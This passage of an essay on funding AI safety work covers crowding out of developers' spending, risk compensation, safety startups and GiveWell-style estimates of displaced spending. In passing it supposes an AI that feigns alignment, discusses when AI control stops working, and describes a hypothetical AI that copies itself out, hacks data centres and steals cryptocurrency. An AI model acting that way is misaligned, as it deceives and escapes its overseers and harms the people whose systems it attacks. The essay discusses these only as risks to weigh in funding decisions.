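Economists have a well-known result of this kind for public goods, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily charge for. Peter Warr showed in 1983 that if several people voluntarily contribute to the same public good, redistributing income among them doesn't change the total amount they provide. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a more general version in 1986, which holds as long as nobody loses more income than they were contributing.

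To prove this, suppose two developers both pay for safety research that they share. Each developer's own resources, plus what the other contributes, make up the total it can divide between shared research and everything else. If $5 is moved from developer A to developer B and B spends it on research, A has $5 less of its own but benefits from $5 more of B's research. A's total hasn't changed, so A wants the same amount of research as before and gets it by contributing $5 less. B has $5 more of its own but benefits from $5 less of A's research, so its total hasn't changed either, and it has no reason to do anything other than spend the $5 on research. Total research spending and each developer's other spending therefore stay the same.

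A tax also displaces the developer's own safety spending in the budget example. If a government takes 5 from the developer and spends it on identical safety work, the developer has 95 left and cuts its own safety spending from 10 to 5. Total safety spending stays at 10 and capabilities spending stays at 90. A grant differs from the tax because the donor's money comes from outside. The developer is in effect 5 richer and devotes a tenth of that gain to safety, which accounts for the extra 0.5.

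A grant adds even less to safety spending when there are more developers. Suppose five developers each have a budget of 100, the same profit function and full use of one another's safety work. Each wants its capabilities spending to be nine times total safety spending. Their combined capabilities spending is therefore 45 times total safety spending, and the two must sum to the five budgets plus the grant. Each dollar of the grant adds 1/46 of a dollar, or about two cents, to safety spending, compared with ten cents for a single developer.

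These results depend on several assumptions that may not hold for AI safety:

- The developers must already be paying for the work. A grant for something that no developer funds has nothing to displace, which is why the argument exempts treaty verification.
- The donor's work must be a perfect substitute for the developer's. An outside team may lack access to the newest models, or may publish results that a developer would have kept secret, and either difference makes the substitution incomplete.
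- Each developer must care only about the total amount of safety work. A developer that wants credit with customers or regulators for its own efforts has a reason to keep spending.
- The grant must not make the developer's own safety work more profitable. If it does, it may have leverage instead.
- The grant must not change the price of safety work. If a donor offers to pay half the cost of all the developer's safety work, the developer in the example still spends 10 of its own money, total safety rises to 20 and capabilities spending stays at 90. The donor's 10 adds 10, whereas an unconditional grant of 10 would have added 1. (A real donor would also have to check that the developer doesn't simply relabel other work as safety.)
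- The developer must know about the grant and be able to change its plans.

Whether the last assumption holds depends partly on timing. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on how people respond when something becomes safer, points out that people adjust their plans in response to one another, but only after a delay. A donor should therefore expect less displacement this year than over the next five years. Studies of other fields have measured how much grants displaced private spending, and the neutrality theorem can't replace those measurements.

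### Safer systems and bolder developers

Even if a grant increases the total amount of safety work, it may not reduce risk, because the developer may respond by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. The classic example is Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

*Notes on risk compensation* models one developer that does no safety work of its own, so there is nothing for outsiders to displace. The chance that its AI doesn't cause a catastrophe is

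*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*),

where *C* is now the level of capabilities and *S* the amount of outside safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, and otherwise it gets nothing. The constant *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. It chooses *C* to make *P* × (*C* + *k*) as large as possible.

One more unit of *C* raises the benefit by the fraction 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by the fraction 1/*S*. The developer stops raising *C* when these fractions are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. If *k* is zero, the developer sets *C* equal to *S*, and the chance of survival is e^(−1), about 37%, no matter how much safety work anyone does.

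If *k* is positive, which is the more natural assumption, extra safety work lowers the chance of survival. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 1, the developer builds nothing and everyone survives. If *S* doubles to 2, the developer finds it worth building something, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At *S* = 4 it is 47%. Air travel may have followed a similar pattern at first. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes.

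But later safety work on planes greatly reduced the risk of each flight. The gains from flying recklessly are limited, and once airlines had taken most of them, further safety work wasn't offset by riskier flying. The model has no such limit, because in it the benefits of capabilities grow forever. If those benefits are limited, the essay's author expects safety work to first lower the chance of survival and then raise it. The author doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI, but suggests that training models on human ratings may already have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

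A developer can also overestimate what a safety tool does. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if people greatly overestimate how much a project has reduced risk, their response may do more harm than the project does good. A donor could reduce this danger for the jailbreak tool by paying someone independent to measure how many attacks the tool misses.

### Fewer incidents and less concern

Supporters of the view that such grants achieve little have another argument, which applies even if a grant pays for safety work that nobody else would have done. Visible incidents worry companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. That effort reduces incidents, so people relax and do less. Supporters compare this to a thermostat. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate given the incidents people have seen, even if it isn't. For example, an AI that only pretends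 to share its developer's goals may cause no visible trouble until it is too late.

On this argument, a grant that prevents small incidents also prevents the concern they would have caused. Other people then do less safety work, and in the long run total effort may be no higher than without the grant. This would not hold if a group of donors were rich enough to pay for more safety work than everyone else would have demanded.

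How much of the grant is offset depends on how people respond to incidents. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of incidents per year is 1,000 divided by total safety spending in millions of dollars. Developers spend $100 million a year, so there are ten incidents. A donor then adds $20 million a year.

If developers always spend $10 million for each incident they see, total spending settles at about $110 million and incidents at about nine, so roughly half of the grant remains as additional spending. If developers instead keep cutting their budgets until incidents return to ten, total spending returns to $100 million and the donor has achieved nothing. Only this second response works like a thermostat, because it assumes that people tolerate a fixed number of incidents and always return to it. Supporters of the view describe the real process as delayed and jerky, with governments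 sometimes doing too much or too little.

Some supporters go further and say that preventing incidents may be slightly harmful. They divide the future into three phases:

1. AI systems can't take over the world, even without special precautions.
2. AI systems could take over, but methods of AI control stop them. These methods, such as monitoring, limit the damage an AI can do even if it is trying to cause harm.
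3. Control no longer works, so people's safety depends on the AI systems being aligned or willing to accept correction.

If people are likely to enter the third phase unprepared, an alarming but survivable incident before then might lead governments to agree a treaty. Supporters would therefore prefer developers to have control methods ready for the second phase but not use them too early. They favour control research that stays secret until then, and are unsure about publishing it. Evaluations that expose misaligned behaviour can raise concern directly, but in the first phase they can also lead developers to fix problems before anyone outside notices.

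Even on this account, fewer safety grants would do little harm, because they might only make small incidents happen earlier, and those would prompt developers to do the work that prevents large ones.

### Whether incidents would lead to better policy

To justify leaving a safety project unfunded for this reason, a donor would have to believe that the incident it prevents would be survivable, that people would learn the right lesson from it and that good policy would follow.

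Nobody knows when AI systems will become capable of taking over, and supporters of the argument accept that it could be soon. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If it was the last, a donor who leaves work unfunded in the hope of a clearer warning may never get one.

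Even a small chance of an unrecoverable disaster counts heavily. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the incidents a project would prevent are unrecoverable. Suppose also that people identify the real problem in half of the rest, and that good policy follows in a fifth of those cases. Good policy then follows about 10% of the incidents, so it would have to reduce the risk of a later catastrophe by about ten percentage points to offset the 1%. If only 0.1% of the incidents were unrecoverable, a reduction of about one point would be enough.

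People may also learn the wrong lesson from an incident. A developer can fix the specific weakness that caused it without addressing the general problem, and the thermostat argument itself assumes that people judge safety by what they can see. Preventing an incident can still leave evidence of the danger. A monitoring tool that stops an AI from breaking into another company's servers can also record the attempt, and the developer can publish the record.

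The link from incidents to policy is uncertain too. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* begins to question its writer's earlier assumption that some warning shot would prompt politicians to pass safety requirements in time. The Hugging Face attack has had at least some political effect. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US Congress. Lieu gave the attack as an example of the problem the bill addresses, but he also cited two models that he said had insufficient guardrails. The bill may not pass, and it may not work if it does.

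Supporters reasonably answer that the uncertainty makes advocacy more valuable. They suggest that the world might have prepared better for pandemics if well-funded groups had been pressing for it before COVID-19. They also cite a policy advocate in Germany who finds that politicians are often shocked when he explains the Hugging Face attack in detail. This is a good reason to fund people who can explain incidents and have policies ready, but a much weaker reason to let more incidents happen, since advocates can also use evidence from past attacks and from tests that hurt nobody.

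Incidents harm people whether or not good policy follows. Supporters have in mind a warning such as an AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers, hacks data centres and steals cryptocurrency before someone contains it. The owners of those data centres and that cryptocurrency would suffer losses, which a donor should count as part of the harm of not preventing the incident.

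## The view that donors should fund safety work with paying customers

Other people in AI safety want more safety work that firms will pay for, and more companies selling it. They agree that businesses mostly buy safety work for selfish reasons, but they see this as an advantage because a product that customers buy can spread without further donations. However, much of their advice is for founders, and some of it is not a reason for donors to fund those companies.

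### Why sell safety work

The best-known argument is that customers give an organization better feedback than funders do. A nonprofit that depends on grants may go 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, and its funders have to guess what would help. A company can learn within days whether anyone wants its product, as Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* points out. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Dave Orr, who similarly thinks nonprofits easily end up doing things that sound good to funders but don't affect the real world.

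Revenue also lets safety work grow beyond what donors can fund. A company can reinvest what it earns and sell shares to raise more. Manifund expects money for AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of trusted grantmakers can keep up. Relying on a few donors is risky too. The FTX Future Fund granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as nonprofits and later set up companies to grow.

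A further argument is about where the money comes from. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025. Supporters think that most such money does little good by a donor's standards, so a founder who attracts some of it to safety takes almost nothing from other good causes. A nonprofit that wins $1 million from a careful donor probably does take it from another good project. (The $190 billion covers AI companies of every kind, so it doesn't show how much investors would give to safety.)

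Finally, a product in use can protect more systems than a paper does. A user's request to an AI application may pass through filters, monitoring software and the developer's own safeguards, and a company can sell protection at each point. Supporters compare this to card payments, where payment processors and card networks can stop fraud before it reaches the bank. Once a safety product is on sale, a government can also require firms to use one.

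Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, argues that AI safety won't grow large enough through philanthropy or regulation alone. He compares it to cybersecurity, which lets companies do business online because customers trust their systems. But he accepts that markets are unlikely to address some of the most serious dangers, including misaligned AI that threatens human existence, and that these need public investment.

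Some of these advocates have a stake in the answer. Ralston founded the Safe AI Fund, a venture fund that invests in safety startups. Its investments include Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI computations take place, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. BlueDot Impact, which has also published a case for safety startups, trains founders and gives them grants of up to $200,000. Manifund, if anything, has the opposite interest, since it funds itself mostly through a 5% fee on donations made through its platform.

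BlueDot Impact is more cautious about its own programme. *Incubator Week* recommends a nonprofit in many cases, and a company in the rare cases where doing good and growing a business require much the same things. The programme's 50 past participants have raised over $10 million from outside funders. That is encouraging, but BlueDot doesn't separate investors' money from donors' money or estimate what the participants would have raised without the programme.

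### What a donor could pay for

A donor who accepts all this could still do several different things with the $1 million for the jailbreak tool:

- **Pay for a task that a customer would buy.** The donor covers the whole cost of the tool, and developers use it for free.
- **Fund a prototype before any customer exists.** The donor pays for a first version, which a company then tries to sell.
- **Invest on below-market terms.** The donor buys shares in the company at a higher price, or with more risk, than ordinary investors would accept.
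- **Invest on market terms.** The donor pays what ordinary investors would pay and expects the same return.

The arguments for startups give donors little reason to fund work that a customer would buy. Developers may use a free tool even if it isn't worth what it cost to make, so the donor loses the feedback that sales would provide. A free tool can also take customers from startups that sell similar ones. It may spread faster than a paid product, which is a benefit if it reaches small firms that couldn't afford one, but those firms would not have been paying customers.

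The arguments better support funding a prototype, which lets customers say whether they want the product and investors judge whether to back it. After that, the company should be able to grow without the donor. Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, find that a firm can sometimes do more good by raising its profitability than by directly raising its social value. If that holds for safety vendors, helping one find a profitable product may do more good than paying it to do extra safety work.

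The argument about investors' money applies mainly to founders. A founder who raises venture capital for safety work may be moving it from a use that does little good. A donor who buys the same shares on the same terms is using money that could have gone to a good charity, and an investor who would otherwise have bought those shares can invest elsewhere.

Manifund itself advises founders to rely on donations only if nobody can pay for what they make. A donor who followed that advice would not fund most commercially useful safety work. Manifund thinks nonprofits are better suited to public advocacy, research for publication and acting as watchdogs over developers. Critics of grants for commercially useful work also exempt advocacy and much long-term research from their criticism, so the two sides disagree less about donations than about whether safety companies are good.

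Funding a company also has a tax cost. Manifund calculates that, at a tax rate of 37%, tax-deductible donations give an organisation 59% more money than the same support from after-tax income. Manifund argues that a company would gain far more from an extra 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. But the 10% is a guess, and even if it is right, it raises the company's average size by only 90%, which isn't much more than 59%.

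### When an investment adds capital

Impact investing means investing to produce social benefits, usually with some expectation of a financial return. In *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), Brest and Born (2013) distinguish the good a company does from the good an investor does by investing in it. If the company can use more capital, an investment has an impact when it provides more capital than the company would otherwise get, or provides it more cheaply. An investor in a startup that sells an excellent jailbreak tool may therefore have had no impact, because the startup might have raised the same amount on the same terms from someone else.

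Brest and Born think that below-market investments pass this test almost by definition, because ordinary investors would not have offered the same terms. They treat the return the investor gives up as a grant. But these investments can have little effect. Suppose ordinary investors would pay $1 million for 20% of a startup. A donor who pays $1 million for 10% receives shares worth $500,000 at the market price and gives away the other $500,000. The startup has $1 million to spend in either case, and the gift goes to its founders and other shareholders, who keep an extra tenth of the company.

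An Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) article about farm animal welfare discusses the effects of a gift like this. A startup may grow faster if its founders have sold less of it, but an inflated share price can scare off later investors. If nobody else would have invested on any terms, the whole $1 million is money the startup would not otherwise have had.

Brest and Born are sceptical of investments on market terms. Buying shares in a large listed company doesn't change its output, because there are plenty of other buyers. But ordinary investors may not invest in a small private company because they don't know about it, think the deal is too small to be worth investigating, or wrongly assume that a company with a social purpose can't make money. An investor with special knowledge can then earn a normal return while providing money that the company would not have found elsewhere.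 A donor who understands AI safety may know which methods work before most venture capitalists do.

In a reply to Brest and Born, Choi defends mainstream investors who move money towards companies that do good. Such investing is reasonable for someone who would have invested anyway, since they still earn a market return on average. But it has a downside for a donor who planned to give the money away this year, because the money may be tied up for years.

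The evidence from other industries is mixed. *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) found that impact investors are more patient, take more risk, and are more likely to invest in poor areas and new industries. It found only limited support for the claim that they fund companies that could not have attracted ordinary private money. According to Rittenberg's review for SSTI, an organisation that supports regional technology development, the study examined 277 impact investors and concluded that about 12% of them add to the market.

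That low figure depends heavily on one assumption. About 60% of the funding rounds with an impact investor also included a traditional investor, and the study assumed that those companies didn't need the impact investor. But an impact investor may have found the company first and persuaded the others to join. As Rittenberg points out, the study looked for this effect only in the locations where traditional investors later invested, so it could have missed a single deal that came from an introduction. SSTI's members include some of the funds in the study, but the criticism is fair. The study gives a donor good reason to doubt an investor who claims to have added capital, but the 12% is too uncertain to apply to safety startups.

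### Early money that attracts later money

A grant for a prototype may lead other people to spend far more than the donor did. It is hard to decide how much credit the donor then deserves, as a dispute about the Global Innovation Fund shows. The fund, a London-based nonprofit, makes grants, loans and equity investments to support new ways of helping people on a large scale. In 2022 it projected that the money it had invested would do three times as much good per dollar as the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

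Ken Chomitz, the fund's chief economist, explained its method on the EA Forum. The fund estimates how much good a project will eventually do, allows for the risk of failure, and takes credit in proportion to its share of the funding round it joined. It doesn't share credit with funders of later rounds, because the project might have failed without the early money.

A commenter gave an example of what this can leave out. Suppose the fund gives $1 million, which is half of a project's first round. Two other donors later give $2 million and $4 million, each half of a later round, and the project produces 14 million units of good. The fund credits itself with half, or 7 units per dollar. But if the two donors would otherwise have given their $6 million to charities that do a third of that good per dollar, that money would have produced 14 million units there. The fund's grant has then done more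 harm than good. The commenter meant this as an extreme case, since few later funders would otherwise have given so well.

Jonathan Harris, who had drawn the forum's attention to the fund's claim, worked out a less extreme example in which one unit is the good a dollar does at GiveWell's top charities.

1. The fund provides $1 million of a $2 million round that tests an idea. If the test succeeds, later funders spend $14 million and produce 14 million units.
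2. The later funders' usual grants do a tenth as much good as GiveWell's charities. Their money would otherwise have produced 1.4 million units, so the gain is 12.6 million.
3. There is a 21% chance that another organisation would have solved the same problem anyway, which leaves about 10 million.
4. The test has a 10% chance of success, so the expected gain is about 1 million.
5. The project might have found some of its first-round money elsewhere, so the fund's contribution accounts for 30% of the gain. That is about 300,000 units, or 0.3 per dollar.

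The fund's own method would give 14 million × 10% × 50%, or 0.7 units per dollar. Since the fund had reported a figure of 3, Harris scaled his result up proportionally to about 1.3. He chose the inputs only for illustration and didn't claim to know whether the fund does better than GiveWell's charities.

Changing only what the later funders would have done with their money gives these results, before any scaling up:

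| Good per dollar that later funders would otherwise have done | Good per dollar of the early grant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the later funders would otherwise have given to GiveWell's charities, which do as much good per dollar as the new project, so attracting their money to the project does no additional good, however much they give.

For a safety startup, the later funders would probably be venture capitalists. Harris notes that commercial money would otherwise do relatively little good, so the top row is roughly right. But investors who are keen to fund the later rounds might also have funded the first. If the donor's contribution therefore accounts for 3% of the gain instead of 30%, each dollar does only 0.03 units of good. An early grant is most valuable when investors will want to fund the startup only after they see a prototype.

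### Whether a good business needs a donor

One objection is that investors should be willing to fund a safety product if customers will pay for it. Supporters reply that markets leave profitable gaps open for a long time. People could pay online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it much easier for software developers to accept payments, wasn't founded until 2010. Slack appeared in 2013, decades after people began messaging online.

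These examples show that someone needs to start the company, but not that it needs donations, since Stripe and Slack both grew with ordinary venture capital. They are a better argument for training founders, or for persuading a talented researcher to become one, than for paying a company's costs.

Supporters also argue that getting a safety product to market six months sooner may be very valuable. This could justify a grant if AI is advancing quickly, but the donor should count only the benefit from those six months. If the jailbreak tool would stay useful for three years, bringing it forward by six months provides a sixth of the benefit of creating a tool nobody else would have built. The benefit could be larger if the next six months are unusually dangerous.

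Donors can probably add the most before a company has anything to show. A researcher with no business record may need $100,000 and a few months to find out whether a testing method works on real systems. A large venture fund may not bother with such a small sum, but BlueDot makes grants of about this size. Donors are no longer the only source of support at this stage, though. *AI safety and entrepreneurship* lists several programmes for new founders, including the Seldon Accelerator and Fifty Years, and Ralston describes a new generation of venture funds with aims like his. As more of these programmes and funds compete for the same founders, a company is less likely to need a donor's grant to get started.

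### Companies that drift towards what customers want

A grant that gets a company started may still not lead to the work the donor hoped for. Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, argues that a company may grow quickly in the wrong direction because customers care about improving their own lives right away, not about whether a purchase improves the world. Nonprofits also try to please their funders, but those funders usually share their goals.

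Customer feedback has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a firm captured half of the benefit of jailbreak filters but only a fiftieth of the benefit of tests for a rare catastrophic failure. A vendor that chooses its work by revenue will make more filters, although another dollar of testing would do 25 times as much good. Its sales figures will look good but won't show what work it has dropped.

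OpenAI is the usual example of drift. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* recounts that it began in 2015 as a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, worries that founders can easily rationalise each such decision at the time and end up on a path that is hard to leave.

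Supporters reply that nonprofits also drift, towards prestigious publications and whatever grantmakers like, and that a nonprofit can work on the wrong problem for years before anyone notices. They also point out that Anthropic refused a demand from the US Secretary of War to remove safeguards, even though it risked losing a $200 million contract. A donor can't learn much about vendors from OpenAI or Anthropic, because both build frontier models, which need enormous amounts of capital. A company that sells testing tools may need far less and have fewer investors to satisfy.

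Many AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in the charter. Manifund says this helps somewhat, but that little in the law makes such a company put the public benefit first. Brest and Born mention contracts and the continued influence of socially motivated investors as other protections.

A donor can get some protection through the terms of the funding. A grant for a prototype can require the company to publish its testing method, so that others can use it even if the company changes course. An investor can ask for promises too, but may need to give up some return to get them. Oehmke and Opp show in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* that a socially responsible fund can get firms to do less harm even when ordinary capital is plentiful, provided the fund can accept lower financial returns in exchange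 for lower social costs. A donor might accept a smaller stake in a vendor that promises to keep testing for catastrophic failures even when filters sell better. If the donor also insists on a full market return, the vendor can take the same money from an investor who asks for no promise.

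## Estimating the displaced spending directly instead of scoring

Critics and supporters of grants for commercially useful safety work both make general claims about how firms respond to such grants. A donor judging one proposal can instead estimate what would happen to that work without the grant. On this view, a neglectedness score may help a donor choose a field, but it can't replace an explicit guess about who else would pay for a particular project, and when.

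GiveWell has the most developed practice of estimating displaced spending directly. It deals mainly with governments and aid agencies, but most of its method also applies to firms.

### Three ways to count a partner's costs

In 2011 GiveWell counted all of a programme's costs equally, whoever paid them, for reasons it gives in *Leverage in charity*. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms, had received free drugs from World Vision. It told donors that their gifts were "leveraged" because the free drugs let a dollar buy more than a dollar's worth of treatment. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) bought bednets and left partners to pay for shipping and distribution, so those partners could make the same claim about their own money.

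GiveWell knew of no reliable way to tell who was influencing whom. World Vision might have paid for distribution too if it hadn't expected other donors to. GiveWell was most suspicious of claims of high leverage, because a funder that already covers 90% of a project would quite likely cover the last 10%.

It later changed its method twice and explained the changes with an invented example. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saves 250 lives.

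| Period | Costs counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $5,000 + $5,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 2014–2016 | $5,000 + 50% of $5,000 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| From 2017 | $5,000 | 1,000 − 250 | about $6.67 |

The discount is 50% because the government's alternative is half as cost-effective as the pill programme as a whole. It would have cost $20 per life, against $10 for the programme.

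Only the 2017 method compares outcomes with and without the charity's $5,000. The three methods agree if the government's alternative is exactly as effective as the pill programme. In that case, the alternative would have saved 500 lives, and the charity's $5,000 saves 500 more, at $10 each.

### GiveWell's estimates since 2017

The new method required GiveWell to guess how likely other funders were to step in. In 2017 it estimated a 70% chance that the next programme of seasonal malaria drugs would go unfunded without its support, compared with 40% for the next bednet distribution, which had more alternative funders.

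The adjustments multiplied the estimated cost-effectiveness of AMF's bednets by 0.8 and doubled that of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative's deworming work, compared with counting all costs equally. Governments and drug companies paid about 60% of the deworming costs, and GiveWell thought most of their money would otherwise have gone to less valuable programmes. The estimate for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, didn't change.

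GiveWell now makes these estimates separately for each place. Its paper *The fungibility question* puts the chance that the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative (PMI) would replace GiveWell's funding for seasonal malaria drugs at 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. This difference is an important reason GiveWell rated the programme at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and about 11 times in Togo.

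A spreadsheet shows how GiveWell arrived at these probabilities. It started from 25% everywhere and then added or subtracted percentage points:

| Consideration | Nigerian states with PMI support | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25 | 25 |
| Malaria funding had grown | 0 | +30 |
| PMI had expanded its support | +10 | – |
| Needs would probably grow in 2024–26 | −15 | −15 |
| Much of Togo's Global Fund malaria money had gone to general health systems | – | +10 |
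| Most of the Togo grant goes to a region that UNICEF supports | – | −5 |
| Global Fund budgets were more flexible than GiveWell had realised | +5 | +10 |
| Other funders take the grantee's plans into account | +20 | +20 |
| More funding leads to more room for funding | −10 | −10 |
| Nigeria may be relatively underfunded | −15 | 0 |
| **Chance of replacement (%)** | **20** | **65** |

GiveWell makes separate guesses about the value of the money that a grant releases. It put the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14% of the value of the malaria drugs, and a government's at about 5%. For Burkina Faso, the chance that another funder would have replaced the grant was 50%, and each replaced dollar loses 86% of its value, so the loss is 50% × 86%, or 43%. This matches the adjustment in GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), where adjustments for different places range from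 7% to 51%. At the low end of its estimates, GiveWell saw only a 5% chance that anyone else would pay for a bednet campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and deducted 4%.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for bednet campaigns across the same country. The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell expects it to add only about 46 million. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent roughly $115 million buying and delivering nets. With it, the Global Fund should spend about the same amount on delivery alone, so the grant displaces its spending on nets but doesn't change its total spending on the campaigns. Dividing the grant by 92 million gives $3 a net, half of GiveWell's figure for each additional net bought and delivered.

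A developer could respond to a grant in the same way. If a donor pays to build a safety tool, the developer may take the money it had set aside to build the tool and spend it on running the tool instead. Its safety budget would look unchanged, but the donor would have added less than a whole tool.

### A formula for firms

When the Global Fund buys malaria drugs instead of GiveWell, children get much the same drugs. A firm's version of a safety tool may be worse than the donor's, arrive later or stay secret, so the calculation needs one more input. Let

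- *v* be the value of the task per dollar spent on it,
- *p* the chance that a firm would have funded the task without the grant,
- *r* the share of the task's value that the firm's version would deliver, allowing for quality, openness and delay, and
- *u* the value per dollar of the released money.

The net value of a grant dollar follows in four steps:

1. With the grant, somebody does the task, which is worth *v*.
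2. Without the grant, a firm does the task with probability *p* and delivers *rv*. The expected value is *prv*.
3. The grant therefore adds *v* − *prv*, or *v*(1 − *pr*), to the task.
4. With probability *p* it also releases a dollar that the firm would have spent, which is worth *u*. On average this adds *pu*.

The total is

net value per grant dollar = *v*(1 − *pr*) + *pu*.

The formula assumes that the firm would have spent a dollar for each dollar of the grant. If the firm's engineers know its models well enough to do the same work for 60 cents per grant dollar, the grant frees only 60 cents of the firm's money, and the last term falls to 0.6*pu*.

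The formula also assumes that the firm drops its plan entirely once the donor pays. If the firm only trims its budget, *p* can instead stand for the amount it withdraws as a fraction of the grant, which was 0.9 for the developer with a fixed budget of 100. GiveWell's calculation for Burkina Faso corresponds to *v* = 1, *r* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.14, which gives 0.57, a reduction of 43%.

To account for leverage, the donor subtracts a different term. If each grant dollar draws *l* extra dollars from somebody else, that term is *lu*, the value those dollars would have produced in their other use. In the pills example, each charity dollar saves 0.2 lives and draws in one government dollar that would have saved 0.05, for a net 0.15 lives per charity dollar, or $6.67 per life. When *u* is negative, subtracting *lu* increases the total, so a grant that gets a developer to move money out of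 harmful capabilities work does good both through the work it supports and by reducing the harmful work.

### The $1 million grant

Suppose one unit is the good that a dollar does in the donor's best alternative use, so a grant is worth making only if it does more than one unit per dollar. Suppose also that the jailbreak-testing tool is worth 10 units per dollar, and that each dollar the developer saves does half a unit of harm because some of it speeds up capabilities. Then *v* = 10 and *u* = −0.5. (All of these figures are invented.)

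| What the developer would do without the grant | *p* | *r* | Added to the task | Effect of released money | Net value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly build the tool soon and share it | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.45 | −0.45 | 1.0 |
| Probably build it later, mostly for its own use | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.80 | −0.35 | 5.45 |
| Almost certainly not build it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.50 | −0.05 | 9.45 |

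The net value of the whole $1 million is 1 million, 5.45 million or 9.45 million units. The neglectedness score is the same in all three cases, although the last grant does about nine times as much good as the first.

Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows how much each could matter:

| Input | Range | Net value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | 5 to 20 | 2.55 to 11.25 |
| *p* | 0.1 to 0.9 | 9.35 to 4.15 |
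| *r* | 0.2 to 0.95 | 8.25 to 3.00 |
| *u* | −2 to 1 | 4.40 to 6.50 |

The value of the task has the largest effect, but the donor has to estimate that under any method. Of the inputs that describe the firm, *p* is the one to estimate first, because it determines how much *r* matters. When *p* is 0.1, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.95 lowers the result from 9.75 to 9.0, so the donor needn't spend long on *r*. When *p* is 0.9, the same change lowers it from 7.75 to 1.0, so whether the grant is worth making depends on the quality of the firm's version.

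The released money rarely changes whether a grant is worth making unless the donor thinks that money does great harm. To make the grant harmful overall, each released dollar would have to do more than 8 units of harm in the middle case and more than about 1.6 units in the first case.

A grant's value also depends on who the other funder is. Ben Millwood, commenting on GiveWell's account of its method, suggested that displacing a specialist malaria organisation may lose little value, because its next-best project may be nearly as good as the one it gave up. The same could be true of another AI safety donor. If the other funder in the first case were a philanthropist whose released money does 8 units of good per dollar, the grant would be worth 8.65 instead of 1.0.

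### Estimating what a firm would have done

The most direct way to estimate *p* is to ask people who are likely to know. GiveWell bases its estimates on conversations with government officials, other funders and experts. *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* describes how the contacts GiveWell had built up over several years became an important source of information in 2025, when US aid cuts left everyone unsure what others would do. A donor could ask several developers what they plan to build in the next year, preferably before they know that a grant is likely. A named engineer and a delivery date are better evidence of a plan than a general statement that jailbreaks are a priority.

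Rejected proposals provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) looked at five bednet distributions that AMF had discussed but not funded. In one case, another funder committed the money within a couple of months. Two distributions took place about six to nine months late, one in Sierra Leone during an Ebola outbreak. The fourth was at least 18 months late, and the fifth, in Cameroon, was about to take place roughly three years late.

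Somebody else eventually paid or agreed to pay in all five cases, but most of the loss came from delay, which belongs in *r*. A donor who asked only whether somebody else would pay would set *p* at 1 and conclude that AMF's money added nothing. If a distribution protects people for three years and each month of delay loses a month of protection, the five replacements delivered about 94%, 83%, 79%, 50% and 0% of the value. The average is about 61%, so AMF's money would have added about 39%. This is a rough calculation from five cases, and GiveWell had not established that lack of money caused all the delays.

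A safety donor could do the same with proposals it rejected two years ago, by checking whether a developer or vendor built something equivalent, how late it was and whether outsiders could use it. The results would probably understate *p* for the proposals the donor funds, because donors tend to reject weaker ideas that firms don't want either, and because developers keep some internal tools secret. But a developer may have got the idea from the rejected applicant, in which case the proposal caused some of the work.

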